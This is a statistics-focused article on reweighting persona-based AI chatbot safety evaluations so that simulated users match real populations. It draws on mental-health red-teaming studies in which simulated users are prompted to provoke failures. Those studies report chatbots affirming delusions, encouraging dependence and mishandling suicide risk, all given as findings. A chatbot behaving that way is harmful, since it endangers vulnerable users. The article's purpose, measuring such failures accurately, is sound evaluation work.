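# Poststratification for persona-based AI evaluations: making simulated users represent real ones

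## Simulated users in safety tests and why their mix matters

Poststratification corrects for a sample whose mix of people differs from the population's. An analyst sorts the sample into groups, calculates the result for each group, and averages those results, weighting each group by its share of the population. Pollsters have used this method for decades. The same problem now arises in safety tests of AI chatbots. In many of these tests, a language model plays every user, and the test's designer chooses the personas and how often each one appears.

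In these tests, researchers write a persona, a description of a person (age, situation, aims, traits), and instruct a language model to act as that person. In this role, the model is called a simulated user. It talks for several turns with the system under test, which is a chatbot or agent. A judge, usually another language model but sometimes a person, scores the conversation using a written guide, for example as safe or unsafe, or from 1 to 10. The researchers repeat this for every persona, often several times because a chatbot can reply differently to the same words, and then average the scores.

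*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person may mention suicidal thoughts only after many messages, and that a reply that is harmless once can do damage when the chatbot keeps repeating it. A fixed list of questions would be cheaper than simulated users but can miss these risks. Paying people to pretend to be in crisis is slow and raises ethical questions.

### SIM-VAIL: a grid of thirty users

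Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built a test called SIM-VAIL with 30 simulated user profiles, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with one of six conversational intents. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, a pattern of fearing abandonment and seeking reassurance. Depending on the intent, the user wants confirmation of a distorted belief, permission for or help with something risky, reassurance that lets them avoid a fear, closeness to the point of dependence, agreement that their symptoms are nothing much, or admiration for an extreme state of mind. Each profile talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations.

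The simulated user, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, received a description of the profile and instructions to plan messages that fit it and were likely to cause a safety failure in the chatbot. It could not ask directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the whole conversation on 39 dimensions, 13 of which relate to mental health. The broadest of these, "concerning behavior", runs from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

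Scores depended heavily on the simulated user. They were highest for psychosis and mania, lower for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for OCD, although OCD profiles also drew concerning replies when the user sought dependence or help with a risky plan. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Scores were lower for a control group of psychologically healthy users with the same six intents. Among the chatbots, all from 2024 and 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score at 1.02, GPT-5 was next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. When the researchers replaced Anthropic's models with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. Across the whole grid, at least 518 of the 810 conversations (64%) contained a reply that the judge rated 7 or higher.

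Twenty-seven doctors checked a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings of the chatbots correlated only moderately with the judge's (0.49), though two doctors rating the same exchange agreed with each other even less (0.41). They rated the realism of the simulated users' messages at 4.15 out of 5 on average. This is somewhat reassuring, but a realistic message may still be one that few people send. Weilnhammer and colleagues designed the profiles to stress-test chatbots across a clinically meaningful range, and describe them as approximations, "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients".

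### How other tests choose their personas

The mental-health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had ten personas with five conversations each and reported results as plain proportions over all 50 conversations. That version included no minors, because safety for young people raises many considerations of its own. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) has since covered that group by putting simulated teenagers into scenarios that clinicians wrote.

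By May 2026 VERA-MH had 100 personas. Clinicians set the mix: 30% at high suicide risk, 30% at medium risk, 30% at low risk and 10% at none. Within each risk level, the developers assigned the other characteristics randomly and independently, so any association between social isolation and high risk, for instance, is due to chance. The percentages for safe and unsafe behaviour exclude conversations in which the judge detects no suicide risk. They therefore describe how a chatbot behaves towards users who show risk, with the three risk levels roughly equally represented.

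MIRROR-Eval, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, takes a different approach. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes its six personas: a teenage boy and girl, a young man and woman, a middle-aged man and an elderly person. Each appears at two stages of a suicidal crisis, ideation (thoughts of suicide without a specific plan) and planning (a plan with a means, method or time). The researchers kept ten conversations for every combination of persona, stage and product, for a total of 960 across eight products or configurations. A third of MIRROR-Eval's results therefore come from teenage personas, while none of the first VERA-MH's results did.

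In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) started from 40 published accounts of people who developed or deepened delusions while using a chatbot. They had a language model write 30 personas based on recurring features of these cases: ten in love with the chatbot, eleven convinced that it is sentient and nine with a spiritual mission. They ran each persona with the delusion and again with the same distress but no delusion. Once thoughts of harm had surfaced, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, steered users towards help in 66% of the distress-only conversations but only 22% of the delusional ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such drop. The spiritual delusions brought out the most harmful replies, so the split of ten, eleven and nine affects every pooled figure. That split results from how the researchers built the set, and the cases behind it had all reached a newspaper,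 a court or a medical journal. The researchers note that their simulated users do not capture the cultural, linguistic and demographic variation among people who turn to chatbots for support.

Practical limits push designers the same way. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) notes that testing every type of user is infeasible and uses five high-stakes personas, including users with eating disorders and members of the incel community.

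### Finding failures and estimating rates

These designs are reasonable because their purpose is to find failures, and a tester with that purpose should look where failures are likely. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 600 randomly selected real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. The clinicians confirmed suicidal or self-injury content in six (1.0%). Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker, and with only six cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. The figure also misses people at risk who say nothing about it. Still, if one user in a hundred shows risk, a tester who copied the real mix would need about 9,000 personas to get the 90 at-risk ones that VERA-MH has among its 100.

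A failure found this way is still a failure of the chatbot however rare such users are, and its developers can work on fixing it without reweighting the results. Researchers also don't need reweighting to test whether a particular persona fares worse with a delusion than without one. Even an overall ranking can hold under any mix of users. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 1.02 in SIM-VAIL is so close to the bottom of the scale that no weighting of the 30 profiles could raise it to 2.

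SIM-VAIL's 64% is the share of conversations with a seriously concerning reply when a fifth of users have psychosis, another fifth have mania, nobody is well, and every user is trying to make the chatbot fail. This average is not a rate for real users. Adding a sixth vulnerability that chatbots handle well would lower the figure even if the chatbots stayed the same. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor". This is fair as a description of the kinds of failure that exist, since a more varied set of users would probably reveal more of them. But they also write of a "per-conversation risk floor" at population scale, and a test that gives equal weight to each type of adversarial user cannot establish a minimum for how often real conversations go wrong. Most real users do not set out to provoke failures, and many belong to groups that the test leaves out.

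Some developers warn that their test results do not represent ordinary use. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025), OpenAI says that it built its new mental-health tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, and that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic", meaning conversations with real users. It repeats the warning in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, where it treats production traffic as a separate measurement. OpenAI also says that synthetic prompts for its GPT-Live voice models deliberately cover rare situations, and that the results do not show how safe the models are across all traffic. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), who developed the VERA-MH test, propose in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* to check it on real conversations in which suicide risk is about as common as it is in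 real life.

Outside mental health, averages also depend on the mix. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models the same everyday tasks with different simulated users and found that performance varied by persona and by domain. Its overall task score weights health, coding, mathematics, finance and customer service equally. MiniMax M3 had the best health score of all 20 models (62.3) but came last overall (54.2) because it scored only 22.7 in customer service. A company whose customers ask mostly about health would have little use for that ranking.

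### A worked example with two cells

The first step of the remedy is to divide users into cells. Each cell is a group of users who share a combination of characteristics, such as women over 65 in acute distress. MIRROR-Eval's two crisis stages are the simplest case, with one characteristic and two cells.

Liao and colleagues count a conversation as high-intensity harm if it contains five or more instances of harmful behaviour by the chatbot. GPT-5.5 reached that threshold in 23.3% of its 60 conversations at the ideation stage and in 10.0% of its 60 at the planning stage. Its overall rate in the study is 16.7%, which is simply the midpoint:

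0.5 × 23.3% + 0.5 × 10.0% = 16.7%

The two halves come from the design of the test, which gave both stages the same number of conversations. Suppose now that among real users in one of these two stages, 90% have suicidal thoughts without a plan and 10% have a plan. (These figures are invented for the sake of the arithmetic.) They are the population shares, and they take the place of the halves:

0.9 × 23.3% + 0.1 × 10.0% = 22.0%

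This method, called poststratification, averages the cells' results, weighting each by its cell's share of the population. If the shares are *W*₁, *W*₂, …, adding up to 1, and the rates within the cells are *r*₁, *r*₂, …, the estimate is *W*₁*r*₁ + *W*₂*r*₂ + …, with one term for each cell. The same calculation gives a different result for Grok 4.3, whose rate was 65.0% at ideation and 100.0% at planning.

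| Users at ideation / planning | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% (the test's own mix) | 16.7% | 82.5% |
| 90% / 10% | 22.0% | 68.5% |
| 10% / 90% | 11.3% | 96.5% |

Moving from the test's mix to the 90/10 mix makes GPT-5.5 look worse and Grok 4.3 look better, because GPT-5.5 behaved more safely when the user had an explicit plan and Grok 4.3 behaved less safely. A stress test therefore does not always overstate harm, and no single discount would correct every chatbot's score. With two cells, the shift equals the change in one cell's share times the difference between the two rates, which for GPT-5.5 is 0.4 × 13.3, or 5.3 percentage points. This gap between the plain average and the weighted one is the composition error, which comes from having the wrong mix of personas. It is zero if the test already has the right shares or if the chatbot does equally well in both cells.

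Reweighting does not change the rate within each cell. Liao and colleagues caution that the difference between the stages may come partly from the judge, which may react more strongly to explicit talk of a plan, or from a change in how the simulated users engage. The 22.0% also covers only people in either of two stages of a suicidal crisis. A rate for all users would require at least one more cell, for people who are not in crisis, and MIRROR-Eval has no conversations for that cell.

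### From opinion polls to personas

Poststratification comes from surveys whose respondents do not mirror the public. Suppose a poll reaches 700 people over 50 and 300 younger people in a country where the two groups are equally large. The pollster calculates the result separately for each age group, then gives each a weight of one half to match the census. Statisticians call such groups strata, and "post" refers to the pollster forming them after collecting the answers. A pollster usually ends up with a lopsided sample because some people are hard to reach or decline to take part. The designer of a persona test makes the sample lopsided on purpose, often for good reasons, but the same calculation corrects for it.

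Anyone who wants a rate for real users from a persona test therefore needs to check that the mix is right and that the personas behave like the people in their cells. Checking the mix requires a target population, meaning the real users or conversations that the result should describe at a stated time, and a table of each cell's share of that population. Even a very large collection of personas does not supply such a table by itself. When Bentley and colleagues had clinicians read conversations from the first version of VERA-MH, the clinicians' rating of how openly the user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the level in the persona's instructions in only 65 of 178 ratings (36.5%). So some conversations in a "low disclosure" cell may come from simulated users who disclosed a good deal, and giving that cell its correct share would not fix the mismatch.

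## Choosing the population and building its table

The two-cell calculation for MIRROR-Eval used invented shares for the two stages of crisis. For a real chatbot, an evaluator has to find the actual shares, and must first decide whether to count users, conversations or single replies. The same chatbot can have very different rates of harm depending on which is counted.

### Users, conversations and messages

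Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in a given week. Most use it lightly and a tenth use it a great deal. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Conversations (2 or 30 per user) | 1,800 | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| Chatbot replies (5 or 20 per conversation) | 9,000 | 60,000 | 69,000 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 18 (1%) | 60 (2%) | 78 |

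In this week, 1.6% of conversations (78 of 4,800) contain a harmful reply. If each of the 78 contains only one, 0.11% of replies are harmful. The share of users who see a harmful reply depends on how these conversations are spread across users. If the risk in each conversation is independent, a light user has a 2% chance of at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.99²) and a heavy user has a 45% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰), so about 63 users (6.3%) see one. If some users get a harmful reply in every conversation, the same 78 conversations could belong to as few as 11 users (1.1%). If no user has more than one of these conversations, they belong to 78 users (7.8%).

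The weights also depend on the unit. Heavy users are 10% of users, but they account for 62.5% of conversations and 87% of replies. Persona tests usually produce a failure rate per conversation, and a tester who weights those rates by shares of users gets 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen user encounters a failure in one conversation. The share of all conversations that go wrong is higher, at 1.6%, and the share of users who ever encounter harm is 6.3%.

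Figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 show a similar gap on ChatGPT:

| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (wider definition) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A person counts among the users if any of their conversations that week shows the sign, even if their other messages don't, so the user share for psychosis or mania is seven times the message share. The two suicide figures are harder to compare because the first covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the second also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

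The period matters as well, because more people show a sign at some point in a year than in any one week. Multiplying the weekly share by 52 to estimate the yearly share would count the same people repeatedly. Users' habits also change over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, so a table of messages gives established users more weight than a table of users does.

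### Rates, gaps and rankings

An overall rate needs the share of every cell. Other results need less.

A tester comparing teenagers with adults needs to know the mix of users within each group, but not the groups' relative sizes. If most of the teenage personas are in crisis and most of the adult ones are not, the comparison will largely measure the effect of being in crisis. The tester also has to choose which gap to measure. Giving each group its own real mix shows whether teenagers fare worse, while giving both groups the same mix shows whether the chatbot treats a teenager worse than an adult in the same situation.

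The worst-group rate is the highest rate in any cell. It needs no population shares, except perhaps to decide which cells are too small to include, but it is sensitive to luck. If a chatbot's true failure rate is 10% in each of 20 cells, and each cell has ten conversations (the number that MIRROR-Eval has for each combination), there is a 77% chance that at least one cell will show a rate of 30% or more.

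Ranking two chatbots may require only a rough idea of the population. Suppose chatbot A fails 2% of ordinary users and 40% of users in distress, while chatbot B fails 5% and 10%. A fails less often overall as long as fewer than about 9% of users are in distress. A tester who is confident the share is well under 9% can rank them by overall failure rate without knowing whether it is 0.1% or 1%. B is still far safer for users in distress, and that may matter more than the overall rate when choosing between them.

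### Where the shares come from

Censuses are the most complete counts of people, but they cover residents whether or not they use chatbots. They suit a service that a government plans to offer to everyone better than an existing product, whose users may be younger or richer than the public. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that most published census data give separate totals for characteristics such as age and income, without counting the combinations. The data also tend to omit subjective matters such as beliefs and lifestyle.

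Surveys of chatbot users can cover all products at once and reach groups that companies leave out of their statistics. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) describes a survey by the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one US state. Over half used chatbots, and in each classroom roughly two to four children said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Prinstein added that the children used chatbots for reasons "they would not share with their parents and teachers". They may also withhold these reasons from researchers, so a survey can measure distress and intent poorly. A survey of one age group in one state also fills only a few cells of the table, and this kind of question yields counts of people rather than conversations.

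Companies that run chatbots have the best records of actual use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, draws on a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026 and breaks them down by topic, region, age and first name. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reports that practical advice now accounts for 28.1% of requests and coding help for 4.6%. The drop in writing requests suggests that a table of topics can be badly out of date after two years. The mix of users has changed too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names reached rough parity in 2025 and then passed half of usage. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly wrote in a language other than English.

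These statistics have gaps. OpenAI excludes enterprise accounts and its coding agent Codex from the Signals data, and its June analysis of who uses ChatGPT excludes everyone under 18. The age breakdown covers only people who gave their age. OpenAI infers gender from first names, dropping any name that is not typically masculine or feminine. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) notes that OpenAI has released its first report on teen use, which provides a separate source for that age group.

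Signals has no breakdown by signs of crisis, so a tester who needs one has to use the October 2025 figures. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts weekly users at the time at over 800 million, and 0.15% of that is at least 1.2 million people. OpenAI calls the shares its best estimates and warns that small changes in method can alter them a lot. For example, suppose 0.07% of users really have signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag 0.056% of users correctly and 0.050% wrongly. The reported share would be 0.106%, about 50% above the true share, and nearly half of the people counted would have been flagged wrongly.

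The three groups also overlap, because one person can show signs of both suicidal planning and emotional attachment. Between 0.15% and 0.37% of weekly users therefore show at least one sign, and at least 99.6% show none. Many safety tests leave out the users who show none, but this cell can add more to the overall failure rate than the users who show a sign. For example, if 0.3% of users show a sign and a chatbot fails 20% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, the users with a sign add 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate and everyone else adds 0.10.

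ChatGPT's shares don't represent the users of other products. Clinicians found suicidal or self-injury content in 1.0% of the conversations they reviewed from Ash, which people use for mental health. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT is 0.05%, but that is a share of messages, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, it would be wrong to weight the results of a test of Ash by ChatGPT's users.

Public logs are the remaining source. The best known is WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses WildChat data in which 5.93% of queries involve sexual content, 0.79% violence or extremism, 0.14% hate or toxicity and 0.05% self-harm. About 1% use well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety rules. Logs contain users' own words, so researchers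 can classify intent, distress or dialect without relying on a company's categories. However, logs rarely reveal a user's age or circumstances, and people whose chats end up in a public collection may differ from other users. Yu and colleagues warn of sampling bias. They also found no reliable figure for how many of the jailbreaks ask for copyrighted text, so they used the share of all jailbreaks instead.

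### Choosing the variables

No table can include everything about a user. Five characteristics with four levels each already make 1,024 cells, most of which would be empty in a test of a few hundred conversations. A variable is worth including if it predicts the outcome and if the test has the wrong mix of it. The composition error makes this precise. If *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the shares of the cells in the test, *W*₁, *W*₂, … their shares in the population and *r*₁, *r*₂, … the failure rates, the error is

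(*w*₁ − *W*₁)*r*₁ + (*w*₂ − *W*₂)*r*₂ + …

Suppose half of the personas in a test are women, compared with 55% of users, and the chatbot fails 11% of women and 10% of men. Correcting for sex changes the average failure rate by 0.05 × 1, or 0.05 percentage points. Now suppose 90% of the personas are at risk of suicide, as in VERA-MH, compared with 1% of users, and the chatbot fails 20% of those at risk and 2% of the rest. Correcting for risk changes the average by 0.89 × 18, or about 16 percentage points. A tester who weights only by age and sex, because those figures are easy to find, may leave most of the error uncorrected.

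Which variables predict the outcome depends on the task. In SIM-VAIL, scores varied widely with the user's psychiatric vulnerability and intent. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined this in two tasks on *MatrAIx*, a platform for testing products on simulated users. In the first, simulated users asked a chatbot for a meal plan and said how likely they were to follow it. Some differences between personas looked large (66% of empty nesters but 46% of career changers expected to stick to the plan), but none remained significant after correcting for the 82 characteristics tested. In the second, built around the finance software OpenBB, answers differed clearly by the personas' level of trust, and the four trust groups came out in the same order with all three language models that played the users. These results suggest choosing variables that have a plausible connection with the behaviour under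 test, although they come from simulated users, and real people could differ in other ways.

For safety tests, those are likely to be distress, intent and way of speaking, which are also the hardest to find shares for. Distress comes and goes, and people may hide it. Intent depends more on the conversation than on the person, since the same user may want homework help in the morning and reassurance at night. Dialect could matter if a chatbot misses a warning sign in unfamiliar wording, but OpenAI's figures count users by main language, which groups all varieties of English together.

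The table and the personas also have to use the same definition. OpenAI's 0.15% covers users who give explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. A high-risk VERA-MH persona may be instructed to disclose very little, and a real user who behaved like that would probably not be counted in the 0.15%. Using that figure as the share for all high-risk personas would give them too little weight.

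### Combining separate totals into one table

Poststratification needs the share of users with each combination of characteristics, such as young users in distress, but the sources mostly give one characteristic at a time. The simplest way to estimate a combined share is to multiply the individual shares. If 30% of users are under 25 and 2% are in distress, then 0.3 × 2% = 0.6% are both under 25 and in distress. This assumes that distress is equally common at all ages.

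OpenAI's data show that such assumptions can fail. Users with typically feminine names send clearly more messages than those with masculine names in Brazil, Colombia and Poland, while masculine names dominate in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. Multiplying the worldwide gender split by each country's share of users would give the wrong split for all six. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* describes users there as younger than the global average, with a gender gap that has only begun to narrow. The patterns also change over time. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* tracks how the share of messages from people aged 35 and over has changed in 111 countries since 2025.

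How much this matters depends on the result that the tester wants. Suppose a chatbot fails 40% of young users in distress, 10% of older users in distress and 1% of everyone else. The totals of 30% and 2% are compatible with all of the following:

| Who is in distress | Overall failure rate | Rate for under-25s |
|---|---|---|
| Only older users | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Equal share at all ages | 1.4% | 1.8% |
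| Only under-25s | 1.8% | 3.6% |

The overall rate changes by about half, but the rate for young people more than triples. Someone who wants only the overall rate needs just the separate totals for age and distress if distress adds the same number of percentage points to the failure rate at every age. In this example, distress adds 39 points for young users and 9 for older ones, so the overall rate also depends on how age and distress combine.

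It is better to use real data on combinations of variables where it exists. A survey that asks about both age and distress may have the wrong totals but a believable relationship between the two, and raking can then adjust its cells until the totals match better sources. With more variables, an analyst can build the table in steps, estimating the share of each age group, then the share in distress within each age group, then the share with each intent within each combination of age and distress. Data for the last step is often missing. One compromise is to use the share of each intent by distress alone, which assumes that age makes no further difference to intent once distress is known.

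### Checking a pool of personas against the table

Testers increasingly draw personas from large ready-made collections. MatrAIx has the largest, with 8.3 billion synthetic records. Each record has values for 1,290 characteristics, such as age, region, risk tolerance and taste in music. A program fills in these values one at a time, using a network of 6,999 links that specify which characteristics affect which others. Li, Hao and colleagues added links where a source reports one characteristic broken down by another, such as education by age.

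Their worked example uses illustrative numbers for how well a persona speaks English. In the whole population, 15% are native speakers. The share is 60% (4 times as high) among people whose primary language is English and 35% (2.33 times as high) among people in North America. For a persona with both characteristics, the program multiplies 0.15 × 4 × 2.33 to get a score of 1.40 for native speakers. The same calculation gives 0.42 for fluent speakers and 0.05 for basic ones. A separate rule excludes anyone whose primary language is English but who speaks none. Dividing 1.40 by the total of 1.87 gives a 75% probability that the persona is a native speaker.

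This is much better than drawing each characteristic separately, which could produce a child with a long career. But multiplying the two factors treats language and region as independent evidence. Most native speakers in North America also have English as their primary language, so the calculation partly counts the same fact twice. The program can weaken a factor to allow for this, but choosing how much to weaken it requires the combined data that are missing.

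The public release contains about a million of the personas. About 400,000 are synthetic and the rest come from records of real people, including 323,438 Wikipedia biographies and 113,120 responses to a survey of software developers. Li, Hao and colleagues selected the synthetic ones so that the whole set would come close to published totals for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. They match each total separately, but a match is not always possible. If a group should make up 10% of a million personas and the real records already include 120,000 of its members, no choice of synthetic personas can reduce the group to 100,000. They decided against weighting the 355 volunteers who filled in a questionnaire for the project, because nobody knows how likely different people were to respond.

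Emotional state and intent are among the 1,290 characteristics but not among the four that the release matches to population totals. Those totals describe the world's population, not the users of a particular chatbot. A tester with a population table can therefore use the collection as a source of personas, looking up how many fall into each cell, taking the number required and seeing which cells are empty.

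A simple measure of the mismatch between the persona pool and the population is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their cell shares. If the pool is split 40/40/20 over three cells and the population 50/30/20, the distance is (10 + 10 + 0)/2 = 10 percentage points, so a tenth of the personas would have to move to another cell for the pool to match the population.

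A pool can pass this check on age and sex and still be badly skewed. Li, Chen and colleagues started with personas drawn from US census data, 1,000 per state, with realistic combinations of age, sex, race and state. They kept these characteristics fixed while language models added more detail, first facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists, then political views and hobbies, and finally a free-form life story. When the personas voted in a simulated 2024 presidential election, the versions with only census characteristics came closest to the real result. The more the models had written, the further the vote moved to the left, until the Democratic candidate won every state. The same drift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections and in runs where one model wrote the personas and another played them, although one of the models they tried, Yi-34B, leaned to the right.

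The added text also became more cheerful. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common in the life stories, and hardship was rare. This is a serious flaw in a safety test, because people facing hardship are the most important to include. Part of the drift may come from how the models interpret long descriptions when acting them out, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of the choice of traits. Either way, a tester should compare the pool with the table on the variables that drive the outcome, and set those values before a model writes the rest of each persona.

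Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, measured how the mismatch between personas and the people they represent relates to error in simulated survey answers. They used a language model to turn real people's survey answers into personas, and chose 30 to represent each group, such as men or people aged 18 to 29. They then compared the simulated answers to new questions with the real group's, and checked how far the 30 differed from the group's real members in other respects, such as education and income. Groups with a larger mismatch tended to have a larger error (correlation 0.63). The rank correlation was only 0.32, so a few badly matched groups may account for much of the pattern.

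When their personas came from a different survey or from shopping records, a model inferred each one's demographic group, often wrongly. Another, more direct experiment replaced the inferred characteristics with the true ones, which lowered the error in all twelve comparisons of one survey with another. But the average distance between simulated and real answers fell only from 0.22 to 0.21, so most of the error came from something other than putting people in the wrong group.

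### Weighting a benchmark by how common each request is

The same reasoning applies to tests that use lists of harmful requests in place of personas. In a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail proportions. They propose multiplying the failure rate for each type of request by how often people make such requests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

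They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, taking refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat. Two of the four results in their main table do not follow from the formula:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Result from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
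| Violence or extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 0.806 for requests for sexual content and 0.848 for those involving violence, so the cause is that the main table swaps these two rates, along with the two results. With the appendix's rates, the formula gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence. About one query in 87 would then be a request for sexual content that the model does not refuse, compared with one in 830 for violence and one in 90,000 for self-harm.

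Each of these results is one term of a poststratified sum, with the prevalence as the cell's share and the failure rate as its outcome. If the four types do not overlap, they make up 1.3% of all queries. The model fails to refuse 18.5% of these requests when the types are weighted by prevalence, and 10.4% when they are weighted equally. The prevalence-weighted figure is higher because sexual content is by far the most common type and the one the model refuses least often.

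Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models. It does so within any single type of request, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but the ranking on the total can change. When all four types count equally, Claude 3 Opus does better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, failing to refuse 14.9% of requests against 17.1%. The order reverses when the types are weighted by prevalence, because Llama 3 refuses more of the sexual content. The requests that Opus fails to refuse make up 2.0% of all queries, compared with 1.4% for Llama 3.

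Yu and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration, and they are rough for reasons beyond WildChat's sampling bias. A benchmark's requests may be more extreme than what people usually type on the same subject, so its refusal rate may not apply to ordinary requests. The formula also gives every failure the same weight, so an explicit story counts as much as instructions for an attack. And it counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, even a safe one, such as when a chatbot responds with care and a helpline number to someone who says they want to hurt themselves.

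## Weighting the personas

An evaluator can often use a population table without calculating any weights. If 97% of users are in no distress, the evaluator can give 97% of the conversations to personas in no distress, do the same for every other cell, and report the plain average. Survey statisticians call this proportional allocation. Kalton, Brick and Lê show in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that every case then has the same weight, so the weighted and plain averages are identical. Pollsters can rarely arrange this, but evaluators can because they decide how many users of each kind to simulate.

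Weights are still necessary when the pool of personas is fixed, for example because clinicians have checked each one. An evaluator could instead select a subset with the right mix, as *Synthia* (2025) does for simulated surveys by matching each real respondent to the persona with the closest demographic profile. But suppose the pool has 90 personas at risk of suicide and ten who are not (the same split as VERA-MH), and 1% of real users are at risk. A subset with the right mix would need 99 personas who are not at risk for each one who is. With only ten available, the evaluator could not include even one at-risk persona, whereas weighting keeps all 100 personas.

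The weights can stay close to 1 if the pool already resembles the population. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a million synthetic Korean personas released by Nvidia. They divided the personas into 204 cells by sex, age group and province and compared the cells with South Korea's population register for April 2026. Matching every cell required weights between 0.87 and 1.24.

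Evaluators also need weights when they deliberately oversample a rare group or use one set of conversations for several populations. The second case includes a single population that changes over time. Song and Hong found that the total variation distance between the same personas and the Korean register was 0.75 percentage points for January 2025 but 1.81 points for April 2026. The register itself had moved by 1.60 points between those dates.

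### The weighted rate and its standard error

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 conversations with simulated users at each of three levels of distress. (The figures are hypothetical.)

| Distress | Share of users | Conversations | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 100 | 1% | 0.970% |
| Moderate | 2.8% | 100 | 6% | 0.168% |
| Acute crisis | 0.2% | 100 | 20% | 0.040% |
| All | 100% | 300 | 9.0% (plain average) | 1.178% |

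The weighted rate is 1.18%, about an eighth of the plain average. To find out how far chance might have moved it, let *W* be a cell's share of the population, *p* its failure rate and *n* its number of conversations. If the conversations are independent, the variance of the weighted rate is the sum over all cells of

*W*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

The term for users in no distress is 0.97² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 100 = 0.0000931. The term for moderate distress is 0.0000004, and the one for acute crisis is smaller still. They add up to a variance of 0.0000936. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error. It is 0.97 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate. Over 99% of the variance comes from users in no distress, because their share is 97%.

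The result depends on a handful of failures, and each one in the no-distress group adds 0.97 points to the weighted rate. If the true failure rate in that group is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 conversations will contain no failures. With the other two groups unchanged, the estimate would then be 0.21%, and the formula would give a standard error of only 0.07 points. That standard error would be badly misleading, because a group with a true rate of 3% also has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 100 conversations. An evaluator who finds no failures in a large cell should also report an upper limit for that cell's rate.

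Another way to describe the loss of precision is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as precise as the weighted ones. The statistician Leslie Kish's approximation divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In terms of cells, this is 1 divided by the sum of *W*²/*n*. For the example, it gives

1 / (0.97²/100 + 0.028²/100 + 0.002²/100) = 106

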